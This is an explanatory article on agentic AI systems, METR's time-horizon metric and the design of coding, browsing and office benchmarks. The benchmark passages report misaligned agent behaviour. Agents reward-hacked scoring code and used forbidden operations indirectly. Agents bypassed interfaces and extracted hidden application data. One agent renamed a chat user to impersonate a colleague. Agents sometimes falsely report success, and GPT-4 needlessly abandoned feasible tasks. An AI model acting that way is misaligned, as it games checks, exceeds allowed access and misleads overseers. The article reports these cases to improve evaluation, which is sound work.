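# Agentic AI systems and the measurement of their capability in hours of human work

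## What an agentic AI system is, and what hours of human work measure

An agentic AI system, or agent, is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. It acts, receives the result, and acts again until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. Companies sell agents that repair software, analyse data and do research on the web with only occasional human supervision. Researchers often express an agent's capability as a length of time, called its time horizon. An agent with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The best-known time horizon figures come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous that might be.

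### From chat model to agent

A language model takes in text and predicts how it continues. In a plain chat, the software hands the model the conversation so far, the model produces a reply, and nothing more happens until the user writes again. If the reply contains faulty code, it is the user who has to run it, find the error and come back with it. (Most chat products now include a tool or two, such as web search, so the line between chat model and agent is one of degree.)

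Developers turn the model into an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model a list of its tools, runs the commands it writes, and adds the output to the text it reads next. The scaffold also applies a stopping rule. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page updated with new measurements, describes test runs in which the agent works over many steps, up to a limit on time and on tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write).

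Suppose a library has a program that calculates fines, and one of its 40 automated tests fails. Each test runs the program on one case and compares the result with the correct answer. A programmer asks the agent to repair the program without changing the tests. The model first writes a command to run the tests. The scaffold executes it and returns the output, which shows that the program charges one day instead of two for a book due on 28 February of a leap year and returned on 1 March. The model opens the file that counts days, finds a line that sets the length of February to 28 days in every year, and edits it so that February has 29 days every fourth year. Then it reruns the tests. The leap-year test passes, but a test on records from 1900 now fails because 1900 was not a leap year. The model reads the new error, adds the exception for century years and runs the tests a third time. All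 40 pass, the model submits its work, and the loop ends.

Testing an agentic system differs from marking answers to questions, partly because the agent's actions change its environment. If the agent makes a bad edit or deletes a file, every later step starts from that change. Test environments still change less on their own than real ones do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, used tasks in which very little changes unless the agent changes it.

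The agent in the library also made a mistake and repaired it, which it could not have done in a single reply. Over a long run, noticing errors may matter more than avoiding them. Kwa and colleagues read samples of 31 failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-4 and 32 by its later model o1. In 12 of the GPT-4 runs, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of the o1 runs. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. The samples are small and not quite comparable, because o1 was failing at harder tasks, but the drop in repeated failed actions is large.

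Evaluators grade the final state of an agent's work, because the agent can confidently report that everything works when it doesn't. In the METR tasks, code inside the test environment computes the score. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, thirtyfold if possible, without losing any of its functions. An agent that only explains how to do this gets no credit.

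A score reflects both the model and its scaffold, since the scaffold determines what the model can see and do. METR was able to estimate the size of this effect when it replaced its testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, on the same tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes under Vivaria and 6.0 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164. The error ranges overlap widely. Only GPT-4o and o3, a successor of o1, scored significantly differently, both better under Vivaria, and the gap almost vanished on a larger set of tasks. The effect was modest in this comparison of two setups that METR had worked to get right.

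### How closely a person watches

The definition of an agent doesn't specify how much supervision it gets. The library's agent could ask permission before every command, or report back only when the repair is finished. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or wants to do something risky. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency stop. The paper places Devin, a commercial coding agent, at the approver level and The AI Scientist, a system for automated research, at the observer level.

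Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank designed for remote-controlled undersea work, and compares them with the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. The same term can mean different things in different scales. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, a rival scheme by Morris and colleagues names the AI's role rather than the user's, so "consultant" there means a system that waits to be called on, which is nearly the opposite of Feng's usage.

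In daily use, choosing a level of supervision mostly means deciding how often the work stops for a person to review it. Approving every action is slow, and it is less safe than it looks because people who approve all day tend to stop reading the requests. Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals as an open problem even at the approver level, where requests are rarer. With checkpoints, the agent works freely up to an agreed point, such as a finished plan or the moment before it deletes or pays for something. Alternatively, the person can review only the finished result. The degree of supervision doesn't show how capable an agent is, because people can supervise any agent closely or not at all.

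METR tests agents working unsupervised. Nobody answers the agent's questions or corrects it during a run, and in a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that no task in the suite involves a back-and-forth with a human. The time horizon doesn't measure how much further the same agent would get with one well-timed correction.

### Human time as a scale of difficulty

Researchers usually compare AI systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they count successes. The first models tested do badly, later ones improve, and before long the best systems pass nearly everything. Somebody then builds a harder benchmark, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. David Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, explained in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, that the project set out to find a single vertical axis on which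 to plot progress across many years.

Human time can serve as that axis because it applies to any task that people can do. In examples from Kwa and colleagues, people take three seconds to pick out the shell script from four file names, nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and 56 minutes to write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. Even GPT-2, a 2019 model that could not use tools, can be scored on tasks at the bottom of this range, for example by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, as Rein suggested.

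An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR estimates it from a curve fitted to the agent's successes and failures. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate, and it is considerably shorter. The success rate is an average over tasks that can differ a lot in how reliably the agent completes them. METR examined an agent built on GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at around a third of them, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Its chance of completing a given two-hour task therefore depends largely on the task.

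It isn't obvious that tasks that take people longer should be harder for a machine. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may do so as quickly as they can multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, yet the equation seems harder. Rein answered that METR wants to factor out expertise. Models could already solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can, but they still struggled with errands slightly harder than booking a flight. They seemed to lack something closer to the ability to complete a long series of actions, and the time a task takes someone who already has the expertise roughly indicates how many actions it requires. Rein called this speculative and admitted that some tasks in the suite fit it badly. One of them, an attack on a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, takes a long time more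 because of the knowledge it requires than because of the number of steps.

The data partly support the scale. Kwa and colleagues report that, across the METR tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for about four fifths of the variation in the models' average success rate. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time, and found that it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The relation also seems to fail on at least one set of tasks, SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation there between a job's price, which ought to track the hours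 it takes, and a model's success, and the METR note leaves this unexplained.

The hours measure how long a task takes a low-context worker, meaning a skilled person new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. In one of METR's own software repairs, a contractor needed 81 minutes to fix a problem that the person who maintained the code fixed in five.

### Three durations that are easy to confuse

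METR's time horizon describes the difficulty of a task. METR says it is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously, so a phrase like "an eight-hour agent" does not mean a machine that can work a full day by itself. The note on limitations defines the horizon more specifically as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

Human time is how long a task takes a person, running time is how long the agent works on it, and unattended time is how long the agent goes before a person steps in. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing in one go what a person would write in stages and looking up less. It doesn't publish exact running times because these vary a lot with the setup and the company that serves the model. An agent might take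 half an hour on a task with a human time of two hours. If the user insists on approving each command, the unattended time within that half hour may never exceed a minute.

An agent can also run for a long time on short tasks. If it spends a whole night on a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, its running time and unattended time are both long, but METR would call this a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could divide the problems among many workers. A long task in METR's sense is hard to divide. The typical case is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

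For very long tasks, even the meaning of human time is unclear. People on a three-year project get feedback from a manager throughout. An AI with a three-year horizon might match such a person when given the same feedback, or it might do the project without a manager, which would make it a very different system. METR acknowledges in its note that its current method has no right answer as to which of these a three-year horizon means, because its tasks don't include a manager.

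### Where the idea came from

Task length entered the study of AI through forecasting. Around 2020 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know when AI systems would be able to do the things people do. Carlsmith (2020) investigated how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain's abilities. In the same year his colleague Ajeya Cotra released a draft report on when "transformative" AI might arrive, which probably had a major influence on AI safety researchers, according to a summary published by Epoch AI. Kwa and colleagues credit this work with the idea of an "effective horizon length", which ties the length of the tasks an AI must master to the computation needed to train it. At that stage task length was an input to estimates of training computation, and nobody was using it to grade existing systems.

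*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) uses human working time to describe an AI system's capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Richard Ngo proposed a sliding scale to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI. A "t-AGI" is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t to do them. A one-minute AGI would have to beat people at answering questions about a short text, a one-day AGI at negotiating a business deal, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup. Ngo deliberately left out how long the AI itself runs, so t measures only human time. He judged the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs.

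A commenter on that post objected that an expert's one-second answer may rest on years of private thought, and suggested that the person in the comparison should start with only the knowledge widely available on the internet. METR's use of a low-context worker partly addresses this objection.

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues added measurements but made a narrower claim. They tested agents on 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, rather than on most cognitive tasks, and asked only whether the agent reached a passing result, not whether it beat most experts. They used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On this scale of human working time, GPT-2 scored two seconds and o3 about 110 minutes. A year later, Cotra had moved to METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave the estimate for Claude Opus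 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

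## Choosing coding and research tasks

METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. David Rein gave three reasons for this in his AXRP interview. METR worries most about AI systems that could greatly speed up AI research, so it wants to measure the skills such research needs. A program that checks whether code works is also much easier to write than one that checks whether a short story is good. The third reason, which Rein thought the weakest, is that AI companies concentrate on these fields. He accepted that scores in these fields may therefore overstate what the same systems can do in fields that get less attention.

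### What makes a task usable

Even in coding and research, most work can't serve as a test. METR for a time offered outsiders a bounty for writing tasks, and its guide for them, *Desiderata*, lists the requirements, along with flawed task ideas and ways to fix them.

A usable task is self-contained and well specified. In HCAST, the largest of METR's collections, the instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and usually come with the necessary code, data and documentation, so the person and the agent start from the same information. Such tasks don't depend on context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. Someone who maintains a software package, for example, remembers earlier bugs in it, knows where in the code to look, and can tell whether the organisation wants a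 quick patch or a thorough repair. Clear instructions also remove the work of deciding what to do, which is partly why one of Rein's colleagues wouldn't call any of METR's tasks messy.

METR runs every model several times on every task, so it needs code to do the scoring. Building a payment system that must pass automated tests is a good task, while building a video game is a poor one because somebody has to play it to score it. METR advises task writers not to use a language model for scoring, since it is hard to test that its scores will be accurate in every case. Automatic scoring excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgement. Kwa and colleagues point out that it also tends to make the remaining tasks less open-ended, because a scoring program needs the answer in a set format.

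The score should also be hard to get by cheating or luck. If the task is to examine a disk for evidence and answer a yes-or-no question, an agent that guesses will be right half the time, so METR suggests hiding a random ten-character string for the agent to find. If the task is to train a program that sorts images, an agent that only has to submit labels for a set of test images might label them itself. It should instead submit the program, which the scoring code then runs on images the agent has never had access to. Such precautions don't always work. One machine learning task forbids certain operations, and Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes used them indirectly, in ways that no automatic check could catch, though not often enough to matter for the results.

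METR prefers tasks that an agent can do without the live internet, because a solution might appear online or a website might change between runs. It was also unlikely to accept tasks that involve persuading people, since the results are hard to score objectively. The suite therefore provides little evidence about how well agents do work that depends on live services or other people's cooperation.

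Agents should not have seen the solution to a task during training. Writing a Python interpreter, a program that runs Python code, fails this requirement because Python's own source code is public, but writing an interpreter for a newly invented language meets it. However, ordinary programming often resembles problems with published solutions, so a suite of unfamiliar problems may understate how useful an agent is for such work.

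To keep tasks out of training data, METR also has to keep most of them secret, which makes the suite difficult for outsiders to check. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) lists only 34 of 228 tasks as public. When it left these out, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. The drop came almost entirely from a few long machine learning tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100% of its attempts at four of them, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded in at most 50%. Anthropic, which makes both models, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this kind of task in general, so METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change an estimate.

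### Why hours don't simply add up

A task also has to be one coherent piece of work, so METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. Similarly, it doesn't count a search for a few facts in ten million words of text as one long task, because people could split up the pages. Requiring all thousand mathematics answers to be correct wouldn't make the set a long task either, because the result would only show how often the agent fails on one-hour problems.

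The guide for task authors also limits how METR can build long tasks. A task should have at most one large "hard step", and authors should try to split a long task that has two clear stages. An agent that can do 95 of a task's 100 parts may get stuck early and fail the whole task. Once its successor can do the other five, the score jumps, although the underlying ability has grown only a little. With separate tasks, the score would rise more gradually.

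Together these rules make very long tasks scarce. A 30-hour task is suitable only if it can't be divided among several people or into obvious stages, and many real projects of a week or more surely can be. The guide puts the ideal length at six to eight hours, discourages anything over about ten, and sets an absolute limit of around 40.

An agent can also usually recover from a mistake in a METR task, whereas one blunder in chess can lose a game that was going well. Kwa and colleagues say they chose such tasks partly because successful human attempts would be more expensive to collect if a single mistake could ruin them. None of the tasks involves competing or coordinating with other autonomous agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource.

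### One task at each length

METR's first suite, TH1, combined three collections totaling 170 tasks. The shortest are in Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), a set of 66 that take people one to 30 seconds. METR wrote them because models from before 2023 could do almost nothing that took longer. The person or model picks a file, decides which team should investigate an alert or what action a request needs, completes a single word of code, or does simple arithmetic. In the three-second task from the previous section, the choices are "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". The names of shell scripts, which are lists of commands for the computer, usually end in ".sh", so anyone who knows this can answer at once.

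SWAA began as 71 tasks, written without trying any model on them so as not to favour what models could or couldn't do. It then dropped any task that more than one of the people timed on it had failed. Some other benchmarks have used models to choose their tasks. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, left out those that the best models of the time could answer. Kwa and colleagues object that such filtering biases any comparison between models and people.

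HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, contains tasks that take people between one minute and about 30 hours. The tasks are meant to be realistic and doable by a person with a few years' experience, and they can all be done by typing commands and editing text. TH1 used 97 of them, from 46 families of similar tasks. In one family, for example, the tasks are to make crosswords of different sizes. Because a model that can make one crossword can probably make another, each task in a large family counts for less.

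The one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. The nine-minute task is to find and correct the error in the input files for a molecular simulation, which doesn't require writing a program. Kwa and colleagues say that a task of this length can be at most the easiest meaningful step of a real software project.

The 56-minute data conversion task requires a program. The person has to guess the rules from the examples, write a script that applies them, see where its output differs from the examples, and revise the guess. At around an hour, tasks also begin to resemble small jobs that somebody might pay for separately.

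In the eight-hour task, the person speeds up the program for testing trading strategies by writing CUDA kernels, small programs that a graphics chip runs many times in parallel. They have to find the slow calculations, reorganise them so that thousands can run at once, and check that every function still works as before. A change that makes the program much faster may introduce an error that only shows up later, and the person then has to remember what they changed and why.

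RE-Bench, the third collection, consists of seven machine learning research tasks, each of which METR rates at eight hours. In one, the person receives a language model with scrambled embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent word fragments, and has to restore as much of the model's performance as possible. In another, the person has to work out the best balance between a model's size and the length of its training, for a training run at least 50 times larger than any experiment they may carry out. In a third, the person builds a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, solve programming contest problems, and the score is the share of 175 held-out problems it solves. As in research, further work can nearly always improve the result, so these tasks have no natural finishing point and somebody has to decide what score counts as success.

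Most SWAA tasks take between two and 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, leaving a gap between them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this gap limits how well they can measure horizons within it.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, mainly to get more long tasks.

| Number of tasks | TH1 (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
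| SWAA | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 170 | 228 |
| Eight hours or longer | 14 | 31 |

METR added 73 tasks and removed 15. All the additions were HCAST tasks that were not in the first suite but later passed METR's quality checks. METR also revised 53 of the tasks it kept, or about a third. It changed the definition of 27, the estimated human time for 13, and both for another 13.

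METR generally removed or changed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring code had errors, or it was easy to reward-hack, meaning that an agent could get a passing score without doing what the task intended. A confusing description can cause a capable agent to fail, a loophole can let an incapable one pass, and a scoring error can cause either mistake. Many tasks needed repair after METR had published results from them, which suggests that they are difficult to write, even for an organisation that specialises in it.

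The additional long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the error range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with TH1 and 2.3 times with TH1.1. The new suite also changed the estimates. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such differences mostly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs.

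METR acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks and thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The error ranges account for chance in which tasks were drawn, but not for a change in the kind of task. A TH1 figure for one model is therefore not strictly comparable with a TH1.1 figure for another.

Long tasks remained scarce. Most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less (METR progress report, 2026). TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, and the newest models could already do most of its tasks when METR released it. METR's November 2026 suite, TH2, adds far longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

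### Harvesting tasks from public code

Rein said in 2025 that creating tasks was the most expensive and difficult part of METR's work on time horizons, more so than paying people to attempt them. The alternative is to take tasks from work that people have already done, which makes the tasks realistic and success at them easy to interpret.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known collection of this kind. Its tasks come from problem reports that programmers had already resolved in 12 public Python projects. As OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent gets the text of the report and the code from before the fix. The agent's own fix then has to pass two sets of tests that the agent can't see. The first set fails on the old code and checks that the problem is fixed. The second already passes on the old code and checks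 that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

Many of these problems turned out to be vague or to have faulty tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Harvested tasks still need a good deal of preparation after such a review. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group runs the benchmark, describes cutting off network access and deleting each project's later history because it contains the human repair. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its computers.

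The benchmark includes a problem only if it arose in one of the 12 projects, somebody fixed it, and tests exist for the fix. It therefore excludes other programming languages, programs written from scratch, and problems that people tried and failed to solve.

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test for new models, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the problems themselves. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

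The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test so narrow that it rejected correct repairs. In one case, the task was to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The hidden tests load a function named "get_annotation", which is not mentioned in the problem report, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task description didn't cover. One such task came from a repair that fixed three separate problems in the same mathematical function. Its description covers only one of them, but its tests check all three.

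OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems still make up about 82 of the 500, or 16%, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. If no model could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be around 84%. The best models were already close to that, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

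Some models had information about the problems that the descriptions didn't include. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had introduced such a setting in a later version. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, produced the description and the exact fix.

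This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers in training, as one would expect with popular public code. It doesn't show how much of an 80% score comes from memory, and OpenAI gives no figure. The two faults also compound each other, because when a test demands a name or setting that the description omits, a model that remembers the original repair can pass where a better programmer would fail.

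OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. OpenAI also plans to invest in tasks that experts write privately, like most of METR's tasks.

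## Choosing browsing and office tasks

METR mostly avoids tasks that depend on live websites or other people's cooperation, but much office work involves both. Designers of browsing and office benchmarks therefore use substitutes that a program can score. They write questions with short answers, copy whole websites, or have a language model play the customer or colleagues.

### Questions with short answers

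BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that people wrote the benchmark's 1,266 questions, on subjects from science to entertainment, to be hard to answer but easy to check. BrowseComp's designers also confirmed that models of the time, including ChatGPT with web access and an early version of OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, couldn't solve them.

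Suppose a question asks for the title of a 1980s novel whose author had been a ship's doctor and whose television adaptation ended after six episodes. Searching for any one of these facts brings up far too many pages, so the agent has to collect candidates from one clue, perhaps short-lived series based on novels, and test each against the others. Once it has a title, anyone can confirm the answer from two or three pages. The scorer only compares the title with the stored answer, so a lucky guess earns full credit. The agent never has to write a report or change anything on a website.

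BrowseComp's designers chose questions that existing models failed, the kind of filter that Kwa and colleagues say biases comparisons between models and people. Newer models answer most of the questions. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 91.5% for the model of the same name. BrowseComp is therefore close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer distinguishes the best systems from one another.

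### Copied websites and computers

Most office work changes something, such as a file, a booking or a customer's record. To test such work safely, designers need an environment they can reset. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code, and the pages staff use to manage an online shop. They chose these after studying about 200 examples from their own browser histories. They then wrote 241 task templates with blanks, which they filled in to make 812 tasks.

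In one task, the user tells the agent to post a question about "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent receives the text of each web page, with an identification number for every button and field, and replies with actions such as clicking or typing. It has to find a suitable forum, open the form, write the post and submit it. A program then looks up the latest post and checks that it is in the "nyc" forum and contains the words "a car in NYC". The agent can take any route to this result. But the program would reject a question about needing a car "in New York", and it would accept a nonsensical post that contained the exact words.

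Some WebArena tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop's website doesn't list, and the agent should report this. When instructed to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of feasible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its overall success rate from 11.70% to 14.41%, the best at launch. Five computer science graduate students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, averaging 110 seconds per task.

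*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a whole desktop computer. The agent sees screenshots, in some setups with a text description of the screen, and controls the mouse and keyboard. The 369 tasks come mainly from forums, tutorials and video courses, with 84 taken from older benchmarks. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, a script then checks the browser's stored data for any that remain. Each task's check took about two hours on average to develop and examine. Students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. The best agent at launch completed 12.24%.

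By August 2026, the best agent had scored 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, and Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Agents now score well above the students, although the corrections make the comparison inexact. The tasks are very short, whereas the 108 new tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts from an email account, charges from a bank's website and employee details from an old report, while a new email changes what the claim should contain. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks.

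### A customer, a rulebook and a database

Customer service tasks add a person who reveals what they want bit by bit. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a rulebook and tools for reading and changing a company's database. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Yao and colleagues designed the databases and rules, used GPT-4 to help generate the data, and revised the customer's instructions after trial runs until each task had only one correct outcome.

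In one shop task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't have both, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to look up her order, compare the prices, tell her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and process the return.

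A program then compares the final database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for both amounts. The agent passes only if both checks succeed, whatever course the conversation takes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this misses some mistakes. For example, an agent breaks the rules if it processes the return without asking Davis to confirm, but it still passes.

At launch, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks and 35% at the airline tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a later version, tau2-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools. For instance, the agent may have to guide a customer through fixing their phone settings.

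### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of succeeding in all of eight attempts. To raise that chance to 80%, the agent would need to succeed about 97% of the time.

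Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task n times and counting the c successes. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For example, if an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 62%.

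The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the agent with an 80% success rate, pass@8 is over 99.99%. It suits programming when good automatic tests exist, because the programmer can run the agent several times and keep a version that passes. A company handling refunds has no such test, and the first attempt may already have changed the customer's order.

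Workflow management largely means repeating the same procedure under fixed rules, so the pattern of failures matters as well as the average. One agent might succeed 80% of the time at every kind of request, while another always handles four kinds out of five correctly and always fails at the fifth. Both average 80% if the five kinds are equally common, but pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task eight times out of eight, is 17% for the first agent and 80% for the second. The second is much easier to manage because staff can send the fifth kind of request to a person, whereas they would have to check everything the first agent does.

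GPT-4o fell between these extremes, with a pass^8 of about 25% on the shop tasks. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others. METR found a similar split when it ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks of around two hours.

### Partial credit in a simulated firm

Longer office tasks have several parts, and under pass-or-fail scoring an agent that completes nearly all of them gets the same score as one that does nothing. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives partial credit. The benchmark simulates a software firm with its own websites for code, documents, project planning and chat. Language models play the agent's coworkers, whom it can message for information.

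The benchmark has 175 tasks, including 69 in software engineering, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management and 12 in finance. Xu and colleagues used a US government database of occupations to choose the kinds of work, then based the tasks on that database, their own work experience and suggestions from language models. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours building the benchmark, or roughly 17 hours per task.

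In one project management task, the agent closes a sprint, a short period of planned work on a piece of software. The scoring program awards points at five checkpoints. One run of the task went as follows:

| Checkpoint | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished issues to the next sprint | 2 | 2 |
| Notify the people responsible for them | 1 | 1 |
| Download the code and measure how much of it the tests cover | 2 | 1 |
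| Write and share a summary report | 2 | 0 |
| Revise the report after feedback from the project manager | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 4 |

Half of the final score comes from the share of points earned, and the other half is a bonus for completing everything. This agent downloaded the code but failed to run the measurement and never wrote the report, so it gets half of 4/8, or 25%. An agent that missed only the last point would get 44%, and one that finished the task would get 100%. The large bonus makes sense because somebody has to find and finish whatever the agent left undone.

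The best of the earlier runs completed 24.0% of the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro later completed 30.3%. Gemini's score with partial credit was 39.3%, which implies that it earned about 48% of the available points on average. OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra don't include TheAgentCompany, WebArena or tau-bench, so the newest models are hard to compare with these early results.

*OSWorld 2.0* also uses checkpoints, about 27 per task. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each got about 49% with partial credit, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 18.2%. A partial-credit score can therefore be much higher than the share of tasks completed. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% for full completion, though Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading for that run. The next-highest full completion rate it lists is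 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Epoch AI charts only full completion.

### Faults and repairs

*OSWorld 2.0* gives an example of a scoring loophole. If a task requires the shortest walking route but the scoring program checks only the places along the way, it will also accept a driving route. To find such loopholes, the designers had a coding agent write tests for each scoring program and had two people complete each task. They then ran several strong agents, which sometimes found solutions the designers hadn't expected.

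Agents also take shortcuts that people in an office wouldn't. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from the applications in about 14%. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that couldn't find the right colleague in the firm's chat system and renamed another user to match. Checking only the final state may not reveal such shortcuts.

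In tau-bench, an ambiguous task can make a reliable agent look inconsistent. If the instructions don't say which payment method the customer prefers, the simulated customer may choose differently on each run, while the scoring program accepts only one choice. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates, partly to find such ambiguities. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, reports that some tasks are unsolvable or lack a single fixed answer even after revisions, and that the way tau-bench combines scores overestimates some models.

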